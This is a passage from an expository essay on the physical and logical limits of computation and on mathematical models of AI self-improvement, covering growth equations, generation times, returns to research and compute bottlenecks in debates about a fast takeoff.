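Even a perfectly reversible computer has a maximum speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated this limit for a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" with a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change into a clearly different state, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second. If all of the kilogram's mass is available as energy, $E = mc^2 \approx 9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, and the limit is about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second.

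Lloyd didn't expect anyone to build this machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors might take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second. Even if each of these counts as 100,000 elementary operations, the kilogram of ordinary matter could be $10^{20}$ times as fast.

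Heat would stop an irreversible computer long before it reached Lloyd's limits. If it erased one bit in each of $10^{40}$ operations a second at room temperature, Landauer's bound implies that it would give off about $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Lloyd's limits will therefore matter in practice only if engineers learn to build reversible computers.

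Memory has a maximum too. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the information in a region of radius $R$ and energy $E$ to

$$\frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where $c$ is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of 5 centimetres, this is about $10^{42}$ bits. Lloyd's more detailed calculation for the ultimate laptop gives only about $2 \times 10^{31}$, which is still vastly more than any existing computer can store.

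Within any region of fixed size and energy, the Bekenstein bound rules out the endless growth of knowledge that Deutsch describes. An agent that can keep expanding doesn't face the same limit, but whether it could expand forever depends on the future of the universe.

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated that the universe can have performed no more than $10^{120}$ operations since it began. That is too few to try every setting of 400 on-off switches, which have $2^{400}$ settings, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. Many problems in planning and design have far more possible answers than this, so no agent will solve them by trying every answer. It has to find a shortcut or settle for a good answer that may not be the best. Genewein and colleagues note that such approximate answers often take far less computing than the theoretical worst case.

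### Permanent limits and earlier ceilings

Genewein and colleagues collect the theoretical limits on superintelligence under six headings:

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, Landauer's and Bekenstein's bounds, and the maximum speed of computation |
| Real time | Experiments on living things, economies or the weather, if no simulation is accurate enough to replace them |
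| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that finite space and energy can't produce, and the time it takes to build anything |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge, imprecise measurements and limited control |
| Complexity | Problems that take an impractical amount of computing |
| Logic | The halting problem, and Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided |

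They admit that it's hard to predict particular abilities from this list. We can't tell from any of the six whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

An AI might also stop improving long before it reaches any of these limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six possible ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, might lose a game in which the other side has a large enough advantage, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems or other agents.
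- **Resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **The hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
- **The algorithmic paradigm.** Similarly, the best possible neural network may get much less intelligence out of a computer than some other kind of program would.
- **Training data.** An AI may lack the data to learn certain skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
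- **Earlier stalls.** Something about the AI that starts the process may stop it before any of the other ceilings does.

Growth stops at the lowest of these ceilings, at least until someone finds a way past it. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing agent, since it might stop well short of that. Two explosions might also stop at different levels. But a ceiling that comes from silicon or neural networks could be temporary, because an AI that reached it might help design their replacements.

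### Are any of the limits near human level?

A physical limit on intelligence can't be lower than human intelligence, because human brains are physical systems. Takahashi estimates that the brain does about $10^{16}$ calculations a second on 10 watts and concludes that physics doesn't forbid an affordable machine that computes as much. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but its energy use isn't. One gigawatt could power a hundred million brains at 10 watts each.

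By Takahashi's figures, each calculation in the human brain uses $10^{-15}$ joules, enough to erase about 350,000 bits at Landauer's bound. Unless a single calculation erases that many bits, brains could be much more energy-efficient, contrary to Raye's claim that they are already close to physical limits.

The logical limits don't put a ceiling at human ability either. People can't solve the halting problem any more than computers can, unless consciousness depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, as Roger Penrose has suggested. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs. Digital systems can run faster on better hardware, copy themselves exactly and share what they learn, and these advantages grow with computing power.

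There are better reasons to expect a stall near human level, but they concern data and engineering. AI systems learn mostly from material that people wrote, so they may struggle to learn things that people know but never write down, or things that nobody knows. Takahashi's paper, which first appeared in Japanese in 2018, includes a scenario in which machines designed by people never become as versatile as people are. He didn't think physics required this, but he considered it unclear whether anyone could develop a machine that versatile at a realistic cost. On the data problem, Genewein and colleagues reply that AI systems might generate their own data by acting in simulations and in the real world. This disagreement is about current methods, and the fact that every AI is finite doesn't support either side.

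### Do the limits favour many agents?

Most of these limits apply to a group as much as to a single agent. Wolpert's example is Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the position of everything in the universe and can therefore calculate the whole future. His theorem shows that any such demon must fail to predict something. He points out that the same is true of a team in which a second demon predicts whatever the first one misses, a third predicts what they both miss, and an overseer decides which of them to ask, because the whole team is just another device.

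The physical limits also apply equally to one agent and to many. If we divide a kilogram's energy among a thousand processors, each runs at a thousandth of the speed, and Lloyd shows that the total number of operations stays the same. That total doesn't depend on whether the processors belong to one agent or to a thousand rivals. Legg's theorem also applies to groups, because a group of predictors that pool their guesses by a fixed rule is itself a predictor. One system containing all of their programs could learn exactly the same sequences.

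Takahashi does argue that limits lead to a world of many agents. He says that to be sure of beating its rivals, an agent has to predict what they will do, and the computing needed for many such problems grows exponentially with their size. Suppose that predicting a situation with $k$ interacting parts takes $2^k$ steps. An AI with 1,000 times as much computing power as its rival can then handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Takahashi concludes that a slight lead in prediction wouldn't be enough for dominance, and that an agent would need overwhelmingly more computing power than anyone else.

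He allows an important exception, which is that an agent that gained a large but temporary lead by luck might make it permanent before the others caught up. His argument also assumes that the agent needs to be sure of winning, but people have often gone to war without being sure. Even a small gain in prediction can be valuable if the other side doesn't have it. In the weather example, instruments a thousand times as precise add only 20 days to the forecast, but a general who can forecast the weather 30 days ahead has a considerable advantage over one who can forecast it 10 days ahead.

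## Whether a fast takeoff needs unbounded growth

The limits that logic and physics set on AI seem to be far above human ability, but they would still rule out an intelligence explosion if it required capability to grow without bound. An intelligence explosion is also commonly called a "singularity", and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Only one involves infinite progress in a finite time, and he knew of few people, if any, who considered that plausible. The word suggests unbounded growth because a singularity in mathematics is often a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and Sandberg complained that the word had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

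Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far beyond human level, from an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. He thought the laws of physics would probably prevent a singularity, but added that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to one. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within months or less, so it needs only a large, finite gain.

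### The standard growth equation

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that relates an AI's rate of improvement to its current capability:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is capability, $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises, $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace, and $r$ determines how much faster a more capable AI improves. If $r$ is 2, an AI with twice the capability improves four times as fast.

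The easiest way to see what $r$ does is to ask how long each doubling takes. After one doubling, the next requires twice as large a gain, but the AI is now improving $2^r$ times as fast. So each doubling takes $2/2^r$, or $2^{1-r}$, times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the pattern is:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 48 months | Linear |
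| 1/2 | 17 months | 24 months | Quadratic |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | Hyperbolic |

With $r$ below 0, growth is slower than linear, and each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last. With $r$ above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. When $r$ is 2, the doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to 24 months. In theory, the AI's capability therefore exceeds every finite level by the end of two years. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular growth.

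Economists have used similar equations for the growth of knowledge. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, many recent models of AI research adapt one in which

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ reflects how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and $\beta$, which is above 0, reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, $r$ is $1 - \beta$, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, and $A$ measures how efficiently it uses them, then doubling $A$ also doubles the workforce. That raises $r$ to $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

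### When a model reaches infinity

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a famous case of singular growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve reflected a real pattern, since the population's growth rate had risen as the population grew, which exponential growth at a constant rate can't explain. But according to Sandberg, population stopped following the curve around 1970. On the curve, the 1970 population would have doubled by 1998 and doubled again by 2012, and neither happened.

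This case gives some support to both sides. The curve described a long period of accelerating growth, but it stopped fitting more than fifty years before the date when it would have reached infinity, and so missed its steepest part. We therefore need to know when a singular model would stop working, and we can't learn that from the infinity itself.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made an early model of this kind for AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the point at which buying enough AI to match the whole community of computer scientists becomes affordable. Write $c$ for the size of the community, including AIs, with the human community counted as 1. Write $x$ for the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and $R$ for the rate of spending on AI. His two equations were

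$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac$$

In the first, money buys AI researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set $a$ at 0.173 so that the human community alone would double $x$ every four years. Together, the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{a(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

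Once $c$ is large, the $c^2$ term dominates, so this is close to the standard equation with $r = 2$. Solomonoff's main case had $R = 0.1$, a budget that would buy the equivalent of the human community in ten years at the starting price. The community then becomes infinite after about 11 years. This takes less than five years with ten times the budget and more than 21 years with a tenth of it.

Solomonoff didn't expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He claimed that the community could grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years, and compared the effect to receiving a century of discoveries, from relativity to lasers, in one year.

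That claim hardly depends on growth becoming infinite. In his main case, the community reaches ten times its original size after about ten years and a hundred times about a year later. It would become infinite roughly six weeks after that. If a ceiling stopped growth at a hundred times the original size, only the model's last six weeks would be wrong.

Some economists have gone further and rejected any model with a singularity. Sandberg describes a paper on the growth of knowledge in which they required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. An $r$ above 1 breaks the first requirement and an $r$ below 1 breaks the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objected that a highly simplified model need not hold for all of time. If it did, exponential growth would fail too, because even a civilisation expanding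 at the speed of light would reach a volume that grew only as the cube of time, so its use of resources could not grow exponentially forever. Exponential growth can still describe a limited period, such as when bacteria in a dish double every half hour until they run out of food.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

The standard equation makes singular growth look more common than it is, because every $r$ above 1 produces it. Ord therefore replaced $kA^r$ with $f(A)$, which can be any rule that gives the rate of improvement at each level of capability. The time needed to climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity is then

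$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)} \, dA$$

The integral adds up the time each tiny gain in $A$ takes, which is short where $f(A)$ is large. If the total is finite, and $f(A)$ is always positive so that growth never stalls, the model has a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

Some growth is faster than exponential but fails this condition. An example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

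The AI's successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink too slowly to have a finite total. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight from 1/9 to 1/16, and every later group formed by doubling the number of terms. The total time therefore grows without limit, and the AI's capability never becomes infinite. Its capability grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the logarithm of its capability grows exponentially.

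An AI might follow this equation if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of $A$. Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", preferred this form for much the same reason. He doubted that knowledge could become infinite, so he was sceptical of any $r$ above 1. But he didn't conclude that progress in a finite world must be slow, and he still expected doubly exponential growth.

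We can see how little the singularity matters by comparing several equations that the roboticist Hans Moravec solved. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started each of them at a capability of 1 and the same initial rate of growth. If the unit of time is a year, his solutions give these dates:

| Rate of improvement | Singularity | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1,000,000 |
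|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Never | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| $A^{1.01}$ | After 100 years | 6.7 years | 12.9 years |
| $A(1 + \log A)$ | Never | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| $A^2$ | After 1 year | 1 year, less 9 hours | 1 year, less 32 seconds |

The first two curves are almost the same up to a million, although only one of them has a singularity. The curve for $A(1 + \log A)$ never reaches infinity, but it goes from a thousand to a million in under eight months, while the curve for $A^{1.01}$, which has a singularity, takes more than six years. Someone deciding how much to worry about the next few years would want to know which curve the world was following, but knowing only whether it had a singularity would help little.

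It would also be very hard to find out whether the integral is finite, because that depends on how $f(A)$ behaves at arbitrarily high capability, which no finite record can settle. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. People who know only the standard equation might still take those three months as a sign of singular growth.

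### Growth in rounds

All of these equations assume that an improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. But an AI has to design a change, test it, and often train a new system before the new system can start its own research. The time this takes, called the generation time, varies enormously. In Ord's examples, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades, and improving the main training process would take months. Rewriting the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions might take seconds.

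Suppose first that every round takes the same time. An AI starts with a capability of 1 and in each round gains the square of its current capability, so its capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule, $dA/dt = A^2$, reaches infinity in the time one round takes. The version in rounds always stays finite, because by any date the AI has completed a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain. Yet if rounds take six months, its capability grows more than three-million-fold in two and a half years, and one more round takes it to about ten trillion.

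A fixed delay has a similar effect in continuous models. Li and colleagues studied a model in which improvements start to help with research only after a fixed time, and proved that a delay of any length prevents a singularity. With a delay of three months and returns they chose for illustration, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold after one more doubling. The proof doesn't cover systems in which some other part of the feedback has no delay.

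The remaining case is the one where the rounds themselves get shorter. Here *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves a theorem. Growth in rounds is singular if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so the AI completes infinitely many rounds in a finite time.
- The gains in capability add up without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, the AI completes only finitely many rounds by any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make its capability infinite. If the gains have a finite total, its capability stays below a fixed level however many rounds it completes. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains don't, the AI finishes every round by some finite date, and its capability passes every finite level before then.

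Very fast growth in one respect can't make up for a failure in the other. Ord illustrates this with two imaginary AIs. To work out how they would develop, we can assume that each starts with a capability of 1 and takes a year to complete its first round.

The first AI's generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on. In each generation it multiplies its capability $A$ by $2^A$, so its capability goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. This takes about two years and one month. Its growth still isn't singular, because the generation times have no finite total, so its capability doesn't become infinite in finite time.

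The other AI takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years to complete round $n$ and gains only $1/n$ in capability. Its infinitely many rounds take about 100.6 years in total, and its gains add up without limit, so its growth is singular. But its capability is only about 500 after a century, and only about 1,050 one day before it becomes infinite. If it had a ceiling of 1,000, nobody would call its progress a fast takeoff.

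Ord concludes that singular growth depends almost entirely on generation times falling towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. A version of Solomonoff's argument shows why. As Hutter reports it, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers after two years of work. Running on the faster computers, they make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. But the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth would take two minutes, which is far too little time to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

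Generation time is different from doubling time. A round that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two months and quadruples it. If the gains per round keep increasing, doubling times can fall towards zero while every round still takes six months, as in the sequence that reached three million. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but does not set a minimum doubling time.

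### Twenty doublings

An example shows how much of an explosion is left when nothing in it is infinite. Let capability be the amount of research an AI system does in a day on a fixed set of computers. Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles capability, the first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The AI reaches a ceiling after twenty doublings.

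| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Capability, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 40.3 months | 32 |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 53.6 months | 1,024 |
| 15th | 16 days | 57.9 months | 32,768 |
| 20th | 5 days | 59.3 months | 1,048,576 |

The whole rise takes about 59 months. The first ten doublings take nearly four and a half years, and the last ten, a further thousandfold gain, take less than six months. If the AI is at roughly human level after the tenth doubling, this is a fast takeoff. It would also surprise anyone who extrapolated from the average pace so far, because after four and a half years the AI has made only a thousandth of its eventual gain.

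Without the ceiling, the same pattern would reach infinity at 60 months. The pattern corresponds to the standard equation with $r$ at about 1.32. The ceiling stops growth three weeks before the 60-month mark and has no effect until then.

The most doubtful part of the example is the twentieth doubling, because few improvements large enough to double an AI's output could be made and tested in five days. So suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first twelve doublings take as long as before, and each of the last eight takes exactly one month. The last ten now take about ten months instead of under six, and the whole rise takes about 64 months. This AI has a minimum generation time and a maximum capability, and it still improves a thousandfold in less than a year.

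A ceiling that slows growth gradually makes little difference either. In logistic growth, the standard model, capability grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off as it approaches the ceiling. If an AI's capability follows this curve and starts out doubling every month, ten doublings to half the ceiling take 11 months instead of ten.

Real improvements would also arrive less regularly than in the table. In another model, Li and colleagues let doublings come at random times, with an average wait that falls by about a quarter after each one. This meets both of Ord's conditions, so the growth is singular even though it happens in steps. With their illustrative numbers, the singularity comes 19 months from the start on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it comes before about 10 months and a 5 per cent chance that it comes after 32. Depending on luck, the same progress could look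 like a sudden takeoff or a fairly slow one.

Ord thinks a real explosion might have four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Capability grows exponentially again, but at a machine's pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

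The version of the example with a one-month minimum goes through the middle two phases and then stops suddenly. In Ord's sequence, growth is faster than exponential only during the second phase, and an equation with a singularity might describe that phase well. A simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a singularity within six years. If Ord is right, such a date is the latest time by which something outside the model must have begun to limit growth.

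### What a sceptic has to show

Finite resources rule out singular growth, except on scales where infinity just means a perfect score. A ceiling on capability is enough to rule it out, because it makes the total gain finite. A minimum generation time is also enough, because the AI can then complete only finitely many rounds by any date. But a fast takeoff doesn't need singular growth, so the fact that every AI is finite doesn't count against it.

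A fast takeoff may not even need acceleration. Sandberg describes an argument of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level. People notice little until it reaches the range of human ability, and if that range is narrow compared with the rate of progress, the AI soon passes through it. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. The world would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

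A sceptic therefore needs a claim about sizes and speeds. The twenty-doublings example shows how much each assumption matters:

| How long the doublings take | First ten | Last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 20% less time than the one before | 4.5 years | under 6 months |
| The same, but never less than one month | 4.5 years | 10 months |
| The same, but never less than six months | 6 years | 5 years |
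| Each takes 12 months | 10 years | 10 years |
| Each takes 20% more time than the one before | 26 years | 161 years |

One way to rule out a fast takeoff is to show that the ceiling is not far above human level. If the AI matches people after the tenth doubling and the ceiling is at the eleventh, its research output can only reach twice what it was at human level, however fast it grows.

A sceptic could also try to show that generation times will stay long. In the table, a minimum of six months per generation stretches the last thousandfold gain from months to five years, which would give other developers and governments much more time to respond. But this argument works only if each generation brings a modest gain. If a single generation multiplied capability by a thousand, the same gain would take only six months. The sceptic would also have to show that the slow parts of the process hold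 back the rest, because an AI that has to wait years for better chips may still be able to improve its software in the meantime.

The third way is to show that returns fall steeply, so that each doubling takes much more work than the one before, and more than a better AI can make up for. In the first row of the table, $r$ is about 1.32 and a thousandfold gain takes six months. In the last row, $r$ is about 0.74 and the same gain takes 161 years, even though the AI has no lower ceiling and no less hardware.

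## How large the finite gains could be

A fast takeoff needs a large gain in a short time, and AI might improve a great deal in the next decade even if it never helps to improve itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, that spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together, these trends raise "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how well software uses it, about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion. If spending stopped growing, the cost of a given AI task would still fall to about a quarter of its previous level each year. A task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

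An intelligence explosion would speed up these trends. Most recent estimates cover only software because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

### The return to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would be much faster than today. Whether it would then keep accelerating depends on whether the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the two opposing forces in the economists' equation from the previous section.

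Eth and Davidson compare these forces by dividing the rate at which AI software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown. The result, $\lambda/\beta$ in the equation, is the return to research, or how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, each doubling of efficiency provides more than enough extra research for the next one, so progress accelerates.

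*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a recent example of the calculation. In its central figures, AI efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

He also collects earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.89 for language models in 2025.

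We can translate these returns into time. Suppose that AI takes over all research on a fixed set of computers, that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If the return is $q$, each doubling takes $2^{1/q-1}$ times as long as the one before:

| Evidence | Return | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
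|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 months |
| None (the threshold) | 1 | The same | 10 months |
| Language models, 2026 estimate | 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 months |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| Language models, 2025 estimate | 1.89 | 28% shorter | 3.5 months |
| Top of Eth and Davidson's range | 4 | 41% shorter | 2.5 months |

In the first row, progress slows with every doubling, so most researchers wouldn't call it an explosion. A thousandfold gain in 21 months would still be a dramatic change, since it would take more than six years if software efficiency only tripled each year. A return slightly below 1 therefore matters less than it may seem if research starts out fast enough, but at 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, the same gain would take about 1,500 years.

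The data can't yet narrow this range much. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill published their estimates, warns that researchers measure research effort badly. For example, counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from other fields. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

### From returns to years of progress

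Davidson and Houlden also guessed that automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software could become $10^6$ to $10^{16}$ times as efficient before it reached a ceiling. Combining these guesses with their estimates of returns, they gave about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

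If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' figure, it grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. If the ceiling is at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, software alone could deliver the thousandfold gain but not the ten-billionfold one. Nobody has measured how far away the ceiling is, but it would have to be very close to prevent a thousandfold gain.

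Gains of this size would also separate rivals that start close together. Suppose two companies have the same computers and both follow the path for a return of 1.2, but one is three months behind. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the follower hasn't completed its fourth, and the leader's software is about 70 times as efficient as the follower's. If efficiency only tripled each year, a three-month lead would make the leader's software 1.3 times as efficient. The follower could catch up sooner by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

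Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whose 2026 simulation reaches a singularity within six years, also considered feedback outside software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Under their assumptions, the strengths of these loops add up, and the total has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through money add 0.4, the total is 1.1, although neither would be enough alone. But the loops through money are slower, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation has no ceiling, so it can't be used to estimate how large the gain would be.

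### When computing power runs short

The times in the table assume that adding AI researchers is enough to get more research done. But researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

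Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on computing and labour, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $Y$ is research output, $K$ is computing power for experiments, and $L$ is research labour, including the work of AI. The exponent $\rho$ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, so does $Y$.

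If $K$ stays at 1 and $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as $L$ grows, so $Y$ approaches $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$. When $\rho$ is $-1$, this limit is 2. When $\rho$ is $-0.2$, it is $2^5$, or 32.

| $\rho$ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| $-0.5$ | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| $-0.2$ | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |

If $\rho$ is above 0, there is no limit to how fast research can go on a fixed set of chips, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. A negative $\rho$ does set a limit, but research at twice the speed could still achieve a lot given enough time.

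In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing, using data from leading AI companies. They looked at how companies changed their mix of computing and staff as the relative prices of the two changed. A company that can easily replace one with the other should use much more of whichever becomes cheaper, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix.

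They reported their results as an elasticity of substitution, which equals $1/(1-\rho)$. When they counted all computing alike, the elasticity was about 2.6, which puts $\rho$ above 0 and removes the bottleneck. They then counted computing by how many experiments it could support near the scale of the largest current models. On that count, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without more chips.

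The two results differ because the largest models keep growing. Suppose a company has a hundred times as much computing as before, but the largest models also take a hundred times as much to train. On the first count its computing has grown a hundredfold, but on the second it can run no more experiments than before. Which count is right depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from experiments on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though this would be expensive.

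Forethought, which published Eth and Davidson's paper, argues in a summary that an explosion could get around the bottleneck. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips may be able to run more and more of them.

That reply is weaker if new algorithms pay off mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability is

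$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to use the better algorithms.

### When people are the bottleneck

People could also hold back research if AI can do most of its tasks but not all of them. Tadepalli's model treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply total research output by at most

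$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At his central value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks can raise output at most sixfold, and automating 90 per cent can raise it at most about 370-fold. Either limit would leave room for a great deal of progress, but AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks if progress is to keep accelerating.

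Tadepalli shows that an explosion on fixed computers requires AI both to become more efficient fast enough and to learn new research tasks fast enough. Learning new tasks isn't enough by itself, since it only spreads the same computing power over more work. He estimated the rate of learning from METR's time horizons and task lengths, and found that it was probably more than sufficient. Both returns have to be above 1, and the return is 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency.

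He ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency improves. No explosions occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth had one. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck could prevent an explosion even where both conditions hold.

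### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

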